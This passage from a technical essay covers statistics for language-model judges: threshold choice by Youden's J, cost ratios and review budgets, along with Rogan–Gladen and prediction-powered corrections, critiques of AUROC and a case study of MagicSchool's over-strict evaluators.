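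Applied to the running example, the ratio gives a different best threshold for different systems:

| Threshold | J | Ratio when 5% of outputs are acceptable | when 50% are | when 95% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | **1.40** | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.20 | **1.01** | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.75 | **1.22** |

Choosing the threshold by J gives 4 for every system. But a stricter threshold separates weak systems better, and a more lenient one separates strong systems better, even though J is only 0.30 at threshold 2.

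The ratio also changes the conclusions from Collot and colleagues' own examples. In the first, judge A's large lead in J almost disappears, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.53. In the second, 20% of outputs are violations. One judge catches 25% of these and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable outputs, while the other catches 20% and never flags an acceptable output. Their J values are 0.225 and 0.20, and Collot and colleagues criticize accuracy for ranking the second judge higher. But accuracy happened to rank the better judge first. The second judge has the higher ratio, 1.02 against 0.88, and the first would need about a third more outputs to separate two systems equally well.

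There is a fair argument for J when outputs take little time or money to produce and grade. Grading more of them reduces random noise, but the measured difference stays shrunken however many the judge grades. This argument does not help with a benchmark of 500 fixed questions, or with agents that take hours over each task.

The reply would also imply that J hardly matters for ranking, since with unlimited outputs any judge with J above 0 and the same error rates on both systems will put them in the right order. J still matters because some errors do not average out. Suppose the judge is biased toward one system's style and passes its bad outputs 5 percentage points more often than the other system's. If 40% of that system's outputs are bad, the bias adds 2 points to its measured pass rate, however many outputs are graded. That is tolerable against the 10-point measured difference at threshold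 4, but it is a third of the 6-point difference at threshold 2. A high J gives the comparison some margin against unnoticed biases.

### Correcting the pass rate afterwards

A developer who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can undo the shrinking by solving the first formula for x:

x = (measured pass rate − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the running example, it recovers both true rates. A measured rate of 50% at threshold 4 becomes (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 = 60%, and a measured rate of 89% at threshold 2 becomes (0.89 − 0.65)/0.30 = 80%.

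The correction removes a systematic error but magnifies random ones. Dividing by J turns an error of one point in the measured rate into an error of 1/J points, which is 2 points at threshold 4 and 3.3 at threshold 2. The variance therefore grows as 1/J². The formula fails at J = 0, because the judge then passes the same share of outputs whatever the true rate. It can also give impossible rates, such as −17% for a measured rate of 60% at threshold 2. Such a result means that the assumed error rates do not fit the outputs or that the sample was unlucky.

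In practice the developer has to estimate TPR and FPR from labelled outputs. Let n be the number of outputs graded only by the judge, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers labelled acceptable and unacceptable. With y for the measured pass rate, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[ y(1 − y)/n + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / J²

Grading more outputs reduces only the first term. The other two depend on people.

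A medical example shows how much the labels can matter. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had caught 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people, an excellent result with a J of 0.91. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the false alarm rate, which rests on those 32 people.

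When a developer compares two systems and corrects both scores with the same known error rates, the correction divides the measured difference and its random error by the same J. This makes the difference accurate on average, but it doesn't change the strength of the evidence that the systems differ.

Researchers who estimate class proportions in large datasets call the same formula the adjusted count and have tried several rules for choosing the threshold. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) lists George Forman's rules. One, called MAX, takes the threshold with the highest J, and another takes the threshold where TPR is about 0.5. A third, Median Sweep, corrects the measured rate at every threshold and takes the median of the results. According to *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023), Median Sweep has been the best method of this family on average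 across a variety of datasets. This is a small point in favour of the whole curve, because Median Sweep uses all of it to estimate a single pass rate.

### How many labels the correction needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared in 2025 and was a paper at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, works through a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. Its raw pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6x. A system with a true rate of 20% therefore measures 42%, and one with a true rate of 95% measures 87%. Raw scores are too high below a true rate of 75% and too low above it. At 75% exactly, the false passes and false fails cancel out. (For the judge in the running example, they cancel at 40% with threshold 4 and at 93% with threshold 2.)

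The paper's 95% confidence interval uses the variance formula above, with small adjustments that keep it reliable when labels are few. If the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs, the interval's width depends only on the labels. The paper says that at a raw score of 0.3, an interval less than 0.1 wide needs about 200 labels, half of them for acceptable outputs. The requirement looks closer to 180 of each kind by the paper's own formula. This is an easy case because a raw score of 0.3 equals the judge's FPR, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval loses its lower half, since a pass rate cannot be negative. At a raw score of 0.5, where the corrected rate is one third, an interval that narrow requires nearly 900 labels by the same formula.

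An unequal split can save some of them. When most outputs are bad, most of the judge's errors are false passes, so the FPR deserves more of the labels. The paper's rule for a judge with low error rates is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/y − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

For the judge above, this means labeling about four unacceptable outputs for each acceptable one at a raw score of 0.3, and about five acceptable outputs for each unacceptable one at 0.9. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, the method starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and uses the results to allocate the rest.

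Someone who can collect several hundred labels could instead skip the judge and report the share of acceptable outputs among the labelled ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the two options for judges whose TPR and TNR are equal. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected estimate has the lower variance only if both rates exceed 0.854 and the system's true pass rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. With both rates at 0.9, the true pass rate has to lie between about 17% and 83%. The paper's conference poster plots several current judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none of them was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

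Safety tests against a fixed limit face the same shortage. *Noisy but Valid* adjusts the limit rather than the judge's measured failure rate. Suppose a system must fail less than 10% of the time. At threshold 4, the running example's judge rejects 80% of bad outputs and 30% of good ones, so a system exactly at the limit would have a measured failure rate of 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 35%. The method then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. With 50 labels of each kind and 10,000 graded outputs, the adjusted limit is about 25%. Even a system that never failed would have a measured rate of about 30%, above that limit, and would usually be refused. The paper's simulations also show a large gap between a test with estimated error rates and an ideal one with known rates.

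### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates, although the labels are also direct evidence about the pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them for both. In its simplest form, a random sample of the system's outputs gets human labels as well as verdicts, and

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

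with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. If the judge passes 60% of all outputs, and in the labelled sample people pass 80% and the judge 60%, the corrected rate is 80%. There is no division by J, so a weak judge does not blow up the errors.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds a weighted adjustment:

corrected rate = human pass rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

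The second term corrects for chance differences between the labelled sample and the other outputs. If the judge passes fewer of the labelled outputs than of the others, the sample was probably a little worse than average. The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance. It falls towards zero as J does, so with a useless judge the method returns the estimate from the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible for pass/fail verdicts. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the running example at threshold 4, with 100 randomly chosen labels, unlimited graded outputs and a true pass rate of 50%:

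| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.6 points |
| PPI | 5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 4.3 points |

A judge with a J of 0.5 and an AUROC above 0.8 makes 100 labels as useful as about 134 would be without it. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the developer would have done better to ignore the judge.

The order is the same on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and kept the human votes for a random tenth of each set, or 40 to 50 votes. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative. For some pairings, the intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. By the textbook formula,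 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have contributed nothing.

A judge's value to PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example above, ρ² is 0.25. For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² = (J/s)² × x(1 − x), where s is the standard deviation of the verdicts. So J/s, the ratio that determined which judge separates two systems better, also determines how many labels a judge saves.

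Arawjo also shows what can happen without a correction, using 860 real essays by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between four essay topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models agreed well with people (weighted kappa 0.66), but it rated essays on one topic too high and essays on another too low, so a test of its raw scores would have found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). With 30 human labels for each topic, PPI removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the raw scores gave the false result every time and the corrected analysis gave it 3.7% of the time. The scores were ratings from 1 to 5, but the same problem applies to passes and fails, because overall agreement does not show whether a judge favours one group over another.

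### What each correction assumes

PPI needs labels that represent the outputs under test. Suppose a developer labels a sample in which half the outputs are acceptable. At threshold 4 the judge passes 45% of the sample, so PPI adds 5 points to the judge's pass rate. On a system with a true rate of 80%, the judge passes 60% of outputs and PPI estimates 65%. Rogan–Gladen gives 80%, because it uses TPR and FPR, which do not depend on the share of acceptable outputs. A developer can therefore label one set of outputs and reuse the error rates for every later system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents this as its main argument for accepting Rogan–Gladen's higher variance.

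The saving depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on every system. If the rates differ, a low J makes the resulting error larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With separate rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

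The problem was milder on mathematics questions. The two models were almost level, and the judge's J values for them, 0.40 and 0.52, did not differs significantly. Shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ was within about a point of the truth. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, plus the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. That requires labels for each system, which removes much of the advantage of shared rates. Once a developer has those labels, PPI++ is usually the better way to use them.

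PPI also weakens the case for evaluating a judge at a single threshold, because it does not need one. Chen, Lu and colleagues extend the method to judges that give ratings or continuous scores. They use the labelled sample to estimate what share of outputs is acceptable at each score, and use these shares in place of the verdicts. In the running example, 89% of outputs that score 5 are acceptable, 67% of those that score 4, and so on down to 12.5% of those that score 1. Using all five shares makes 100 labels worth about 145, compared with 134 for verdicts at threshold 4. The gain is modest, but the developer's carefully chosen threshold was only discarding information. TPR and FPR at the threshold in use are still the right description of a judge that reports only pass or fail, or whose raw pass rates people will read without correction.

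## The case for setting the threshold by costs

Some judges decide which outputs reach users, or which ones an analyst has to read. A false pass then releases a bad output, and a false rejection discards a good one or wastes a reviewer's time. The third main view is that the threshold should depend on the costs of these two errors and on how many outputs people have time to review. Defenders of this view add that any threshold makes sense only for some range of cost ratios, so a developer who picks one on other grounds is still making an assumption about costs, but without examining it.

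### The cost rule

Write C_FP for the cost of a false pass and C_FR for the cost of a false rejection, let correct verdicts cost nothing, and let b be the base rate. The average cost per output is

cost = C_FP × (1 − b) × FPR + C_FR × b × (1 − TPR)

Lowering the threshold by one score raises both the TPR and the FPR. The extra good outputs that pass save C_FR each, and the extra bad ones cost C_FP each. The step pays for itself if

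(rise in TPR) / (rise in FPR) > (C_FP × (1 − b)) / (C_FR × b)

The left side is the slope of that segment of the ROC curve. It is also the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among acceptable outputs than among unacceptable ones. A score should pass if its likelihood ratio exceeds the right side.

The slopes in the running example, from score 5 down to score 1, are 8, 2, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.14. The best threshold therefore depends on the mix and the costs:

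| Share of outputs that are acceptable | Cost of a false pass, in false rejections | Slope needed | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 1 (pass everything) |
| 90% | 5 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | none (pass nothing) |

The first row agrees with Youden's J. The third row is also right, though it looks odd. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, passing everything makes 100 errors. Threshold 2 stops 35 of the bad outputs but passes the other 65 and rejects 45 good ones, which makes 110 errors. Threshold 4 makes 290. On this stream, the judge is worth using only if a false pass costs between about 1.3 and 72 times as much as a false rejection.

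The rule also shows when to choose each of Collot and colleagues' judges, A and B, on 1,000 outputs with 83 violations. Judge A stops 16 more violations than B but makes 64 more false rejections, so A is better if a missed violation costs more than four times as much as a false rejection. B is better if it costs between about 1.5 and four times as much, and below that passing every output is best. Passing everything is therefore best here when both errors cost the same, as accuracy assumes, although Collot and colleagues criticised accuracy for favouring that policy.

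Ranking judges by J also implies a cost ratio, C_FP/C_FR = b/(1 − b), which is 11 in this example. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, calls both choices "almost certainly inappropriate" because people make them for convenience, without considering how serious the errors are.

Checking one step at a time can pick the wrong threshold when the slopes do not fall steadily. Suppose the running example's slopes were 8, 2, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.14, and the slope needed were 0.5. The step from threshold 4 to 3 falls short, but that step and the next one, from 3 to 2, have a combined slope of 0.56, so threshold 2 is the best choice. Threshold 3 would not be best at any costs. Hand's remedy is to stretch a straight line over each dent in the curve and apply the rule to the result, called the convex hull.

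### Judges that return probabilities

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs that it rates 0.8 are acceptable. The base rate is already part of such a score, so the rule gets simpler. Passing an output with probability p of being acceptable has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and failing it has an expected cost of p × C_FR. The output should pass if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FR)

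Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, derive the same threshold by minimising the total cost. The threshold is 0.5 when both errors cost the same, and 5/6, or about 0.83, when a false pass costs five times as much as a false fail.

In the running example, 89% of outputs that score 5 are acceptable, compared with 67% of those that score 4, so only a 5 clears a cut of 0.83. If 90% of all outputs are acceptable, the shares for scores 5 down to 1 are 99%, 95%, 87%, 78% and 56%, and a score of 3 is enough. The probability cut stays at 0.83 when the mix of outputs changes, but the probabilities have to be recalibrated. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, for badly calibrated judges, searching for the best threshold amounts to recalibrating the scores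 and then using the formula.

Often a judge's "fail" only sends the output to a person. Each flag then costs one review, whether the output is good or bad, and each bad output that escapes costs a larger amount. Flores and colleagues use this cost model, which dates from 1922. The developer should flag an output when its probability of being bad exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a bad release. If a review costs $2 and a bad release costs $50, that means flagging everything with more than a 4% chance of being bad. (This assumes that the reviewer catches every bad output.)

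A team that can review only 100 outputs a day may find that 300 exceed the 4% threshold. It should then review the 100 most likely to be bad, which raises the threshold to the 100th output's probability of being bad. Whether an output gets reviewed then depends on what else arrived that day. When only 60 outputs exceed 4%, the cost rule sets the threshold again and some reviewing time goes unused.

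### When nobody knows the costs

An objection to this approach is that developers rarely know what an error costs. Hand concedes that the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error is "typically extremely difficult to determine", even in banking. In practice people use several substitutes, each of which implies an assumption about costs.

A developer can cap the FPR, for example by letting at most 5% of bad outputs pass, and then pass as many good outputs as possible. In the running example, this gives threshold 5. That threshold minimizes expected cost only if the required slope is between 2 and 8. A false pass must then cost 2 to 8 times as much as a false rejection if half the outputs are acceptable, and 18 to 72 times as much if 90% are. A developer who keeps the same cap for every system therefore changes the implied costs whenever the base rate changes.

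Minimums for precision and recall usually apply to flags, with failure as the positive class, so precision is the share of flags that are right and recall is the share of bad outputs caught. Suppose the developer wants at least 80% of each. At threshold 4, the running example's judge flags 80 bad outputs and 30 acceptable ones, so recall is 80% but precision is 73%. At threshold 3, precision is 80% but recall is 60%. No threshold meets both minimums. If the set had 50 acceptable outputs instead of 100, threshold 4 would meet both, because false alarms would halve. Minimums are easy to explain to a product team, but whether a judge meets them depends partly on how often the system fails.

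**F1** needs no minimums, but it has a cost ratio of its own. In the running example, it peaks at threshold 4, with a value of 0.76, when failures are the positive class, and at threshold 3 when acceptable outputs are. With failures as the positive class, F1 equals 2 × (true positives) / (flagged outputs + all bad outputs). Flagging n more outputs, of which a share q are bad, adds 2qn to the numerator and n to the denominator, so it raises F1 if q is more than half the current F1. F1 is therefore highest when the grader flags every output whose probability of failure is more than half the best achievable F1.

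For this judge, the threshold that maximizes F1 is 0.38, which is right if a missed failure costs 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. For a weaker judge with a best F1 of 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, which is right if a missed failure costs four times as much. The implied cost of a missed failure rises as the judge gets worse, which makes no sense because the harm done by a bad output doesn't depend on the judge that missed it.

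**Net benefit.** Medical researchers use this measure when they can name a plausible range of costs but not a single figure. With acceptable outputs as the positive class, it is

net benefit = b × TPR − (C_FP / C_FR) × (1 − b) × FPR

The unit is good outputs passed, per output graded. On the stream where 90% of outputs are acceptable, the running example's judge gives:

| Cost of a false pass, in false rejections | Best threshold | Net benefit | Best result without a judge | Gain from the judge |
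|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 (pass everything) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.725 | 0.70 (pass everything) | 0.025 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.565 | 0.40 (pass everything) | 0.165 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.43 | 0 (pass nothing) | 0.43 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26 | 0 (pass nothing) | 0.26 |

A developer who is sure only that the cost ratio lies between 5 and 20 can still conclude that the judge is well worth having and that the threshold should be 3, 4 or 5. A decision curve plots net benefit against the cost ratio, or against the matching probability cutoff. Doctors often find the cutoff easier to name than the ratio. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% chance of cancer is treating a cancer found early as worth nine unnecessary biopsies.

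Flores and colleagues average the cost of errors over the plausible range of cost ratios, which gives one number for comparing judges. They start from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score equals the average cost of errors over all cost ratios, and their versions leave out the implausible ones. Few researchers use such measures. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common at two of them, including the large machine learning conference ICML, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

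### Hand's charge against AUROC

Hand argues that AUROC implicitly assumes costs for errors, and that these costs differ from judge to judge, even though many people consider it an advantage that AUROC can be calculated without specifying any.

The argument begins with a developer who does not yet know the cost ratio but will set the best threshold once it is known. A fair summary of a judge would be its average cost over the likely ratios, weighted by their probability. Hand proves that AUROC is such an average, but with weights that come from the judge's own scores. In the running example, each score is the borderline case for one cost ratio, and that ratio's weight is the share of outputs with that score. The last column gives the average cost per output at the best threshold, with C_FP and C_FR scaled to sum to 1.

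| Score | Weight | Cost of a false pass, in false rejections | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5% | 8 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 2 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 0.75 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 0.4 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.063 |

The weighted average cost is 0.0931. Hand's formula, AUROC = 1 − average cost / (2b(1 − b)), gives 1 − 0.0931/0.5 = 0.814 again.

So 55% of the weight goes to cases where a false pass does less harm than a false rejection, which is hard to defend for a judge that decides whether something is released. Worse, the weights would be different for another judge. If this judge reported only its verdicts at threshold 4, its AUROC would put 45% of the weight on a ratio of 3.5 and 55% on a ratio of 0.375. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

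Hand's alternative, the H measure, weights the possible cost ratios in the same way for every judge. By default, the weights peak where the two kinds of error cost the same and fall towards the extremes. H is the fraction by which a judge reduces the weighted average cost compared with an uninformative judge, and it is 0.34 for the running example. A later version moves the peak so that errors on the rarer class count for more. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, the peak is where a false pass costs nine times as much as a false rejection.

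Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result assumes people always set the best threshold. They often don't, and a threshold that was best on one set of labels may not be best on the next. If instead the threshold is the score of a randomly picked output, whatever the costs, and all cost ratios are equally likely (after allowing for the mix of classes), the expected cost is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4. This average depends on the judge only through its AUROC, so comparing judges by AUROC is coherent after all. They add that Hand's default weights are arbitrary, which Hand had admitted.

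The reply is correct, but it is a weaker defense of AUROC than it seems. It assumes that the user ignores costs when setting the threshold, in which case even a perfect judge has an expected cost of 1/4. Hand's objection concerns developers who intend to follow the cost rule, and it still holds for them. Neither side disputes that AUROC is a sound measure of ranking.

### AUROC and the review budget

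In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2013), Hand and Anagnostopoulos later described a case in which AUROC's weights do not depend on the judge. A team will examine a fixed share of all cases but does not yet know what share. Different judges then need different thresholds to fill the same quota, but AUROC weights each possible share the same way for every judge. It also assumes that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which they call seldom if ever appropriate.

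Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, apply this to language-model judges. Suppose people review the lowest-scoring outputs, up to some budget, and let error recall be the share of bad outputs that they catch. Averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100%,

average error recall = (1 − b)/2 + b × AUROC

Hand's 2009 paper already contained this formula, in a remark on screening. For the running example, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.814 = 0.657. AUROC therefore weights a team that reviews 80% of outputs as heavily as one that reviews 5%, though few teams can review 80%.

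The two judges with crossing curves have equal AUROCs of 0.75, but they can perform very differently at a fixed review budget. The first recognises half of the good outputs with certainty, and the second recognises half of the bad ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and reviewers can check only the 50 ranked lowest. The second judge ranks the 50 bad outputs it recognises at the bottom, so the reviewers catch 50% of all errors. The first cannot distinguish the 100 bad outputs from 450 of the good ones, so the reviewers catch only about 9%. Averaged over all budgets, both judges have an error recall of 0.725. Gulati and Wunder found a milder case in their experiments, where two scores had AUROCs too close to separate, but using one of them caught 9 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget.

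They also give the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = (1 − b) × (1 − error recall) / (1 − budget)

In the example above, it is 9.6% with the first judge and 5.3% with the second, compared with 10% with no review. A developer who knows the budget can compare judges on this number without using AUROC.

### Decision models and the default cut

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer a question about an input with a probability and are cheap to run. TypeSafe's Jev was the first, and OpenAI's Decisions API is another. In *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, Levin (2026) observes that getting the probability is easy and choosing the threshold is harder. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to set thresholds using labelled examples from their application.

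Many developers keep the default threshold of 0.50 instead. The cost rule supports that default only if the probabilities are calibrated and the two kinds of error have equal costs. In an example from Husain and Saha's *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026), a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while a threshold of 0.50 catches no failures.

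Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 traces (logs of conversations and actions) from an apartment-leasing agent. People had labelled each trace as a pass or a failure, such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a human. The models returned the probability of a failure, so failure is the positive class. Husain and Saha tuned each model's threshold for the best F1 and required at least 80% precision and 80% recall for an automated alert. Three models could meet both minimums: OpenAI's, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra. Tuning helped these three less than it helped Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash, which fell short of the minimums.

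A developer who picks the best cut on 100 labels and then reports its performance on the same 100 will overstate that performance. Each cut's measured performance depends partly on luck, and picking the highest favours cuts that were lucky. A judge that assigns random scores to 50 good and 50 bad outputs has a true accuracy of 50% at every cut, but at the best cut for that sample its measured accuracy will average 56%. With 10 of each, it will average 62%. The effect is smaller for a judge with five possible scores than for one with a fine scale, because there are fewer cuts to search.

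Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation to avoid this. The developer splits the 100 traces into five groups of 20, each with about the same share of failures. The developer chooses the cut using four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. Every trace is then tested with a cut that its own label did not influence. The five rounds may well produce five different cuts, so the result describes the tuning procedure and not any single cut. If the cuts differ widely, the developer needs more labels.

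Cross-validation removes the bias but not the noise. If 30 of the 100 traces were failures and a model caught 24, its measured recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. This is weak evidence that the model meets an 80% minimum. Picking the best of six models on the same traces also brings back some of the bias, just as picking the best of many thresholds does.

### MagicSchool's evaluators

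Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the company's automated evaluators became too strict for the people who had to read their flags. Each evaluator is a language model that looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or making a mathematical error. The evaluators work after the fact, and analysts use their flags to decide whether the product needs a change. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

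Most flags were false. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading and disagreed with 94% of them. On one day, a vendor's upgrade to the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, and the team spent time finding that nothing was wrong with the product.

These evaluators return only pass or fail, so the team had no numerical threshold to move and made them more lenient in other ways. It rewrote the grading instructions so that only clear, serious failures counted, and chose a judge model for each evaluator. For most evaluators, it also required several runs of the same judge, up to five, to agree before a flag reached the main queue. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the 21 evaluators produced 4,002 flags before the changes, of which 24 were real failures, and 88 flags afterwards, of which 43 were real. Precision rose from 0.6% to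 49%, which reduced the number of flags an analyst had to read to find one real failure from 167 to two, on average.

To check that the evaluators could still catch serious failures, the team built a second set of 570 synthetic cases, 12 to 79 per evaluator, each meant to show an unmistakable violation. People reviewed all of them and dropped the borderline ones. Evaluators for the most critical failures had to catch every one of their cases, and the others had to catch an adequate share. Among the versions that qualified, the team preferred the one with the fewest flags on the benchmark. This rule works like a cap on the FPR, except that the cap applies only to the worst outputs. All 21 final versions caught every case.

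We can infer little about ordinary failures from that result. Suppose each run of a judge catches a blatant failure 99% of the time and a moderate one 60% of the time. If the runs were independent, a panel of three runs that must all agree would catch 97% of the blatant failures but only 22% of the moderate ones. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller. A test set without borderline cases cannot detect this loss. The test set is also small for some evaluators, and catching 12 cases out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%.

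The rise in precision also calls for some caution. The team chose the final versions by their results on the same 2,482 cases and kept no separate test set, so the figures probably overstate the evaluators' precision, as they would for a threshold tuned and tested on the same labels. The two audits also used different methods, with fixed rules settling part of the first and people checking every flag in the second. Finally, the results cover only the 21 evaluators that worked. The team left out five others, which checked whether responses followed instructions and still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases.

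Even so, the fall from 4,002 flags to 88 is too large for these problems to explain. The number of real failures found also rose from 24 to 43. Greater leniency alone cannot increase that number, so unless the first audit missed some real failures, the new instructions and models must also have improved the evaluators' discrimination. The study does not separate the effects of the three changes.

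Rohlfs and colleagues justify their more lenient panel rule by weighing the consequences of each kind of error, although they put no numbers on them. They judged that saving analysts' time mattered more than catching the additional failures stricter evaluators might have found, because other safeguards protect students directly. They say the same rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a false pass reaches a child.

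## Can a language-model judge's threshold be moved?

Many language-model judges, like MagicSchool's evaluators, return only pass or fail. To draw an ROC curve for one, a developer first needs a score, which can come from asking the judge for a grade, reading the probability it assigns to its verdict, or running it several times and counting the passes. Rewording the instructions to make the judge stricter is easier, but may change how it ranks outputs as well as how many it passes.

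### Asking for a grade

A developer can ask any judge for a grade, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and apply a threshold afterwards, even if the model returns only text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* obtained its curves this way. It applied the same thresholding rule to all seven judges, so that nobody could tune a threshold to favor one of them, and it deliberately avoided building a curve from differently worded prompts. The drawback of this method is that the curve describes the judge together with its grading scale, not the judge alone.

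Judges use far fewer grades than a long scale offers. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. On the 0–100 scale the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. To measure how fine a scale really is, the researchers took the chance that two random answers get the same score and inverted it, which gives the number of equally used grades that would produce as many ties. By this measure the 0–100 scale was worth 7 to 10 grades and the 1–5 scale 3.3 to 4.2. (The judge in the running example spreads its scores unusually well, and its five grades are worth 4.9.)

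Bunched scores limit the choice of threshold most at the strict end. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge gave the top grade on a 1–5 scale in 78.9% of evaluations. Even the strictest usable threshold would pass 78.9% of outputs, so if half the outputs were bad, at least 58% of the bad ones would pass. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a more extreme case from grading Thai bar-exam essays. The scale had half-point steps, but all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, so a threshold could separate them in only one way.

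Evidence on the best scale is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. That result concerns agreement on the grade, but a threshold works as long as the scores are in the right order. Gondara and colleagues' results on order favour finer scales for two of their three judges. The rank correlation between DeepSeek's scores and reference scores from GPT-4 was 0.64 for pass/fail verdicts, 0.69 for grades from 1 to 5 and 0.72 for grades from 0 to 100.

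### Reading the token probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it produces one. A judge that answers YES or NO therefore has a score already, which the printed verdict hides:

p(YES) = probability of YES / (probability of YES + probability of NO)

Gulati and Wunder measured how much information the verdict loses. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then judged their own answers. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations during judging to predict whether the answer is correct. The last three columns show the share of wrong answers caught when people review the lowest-ranked 5% of answers. The maximum is the share a perfect ranking would catch.

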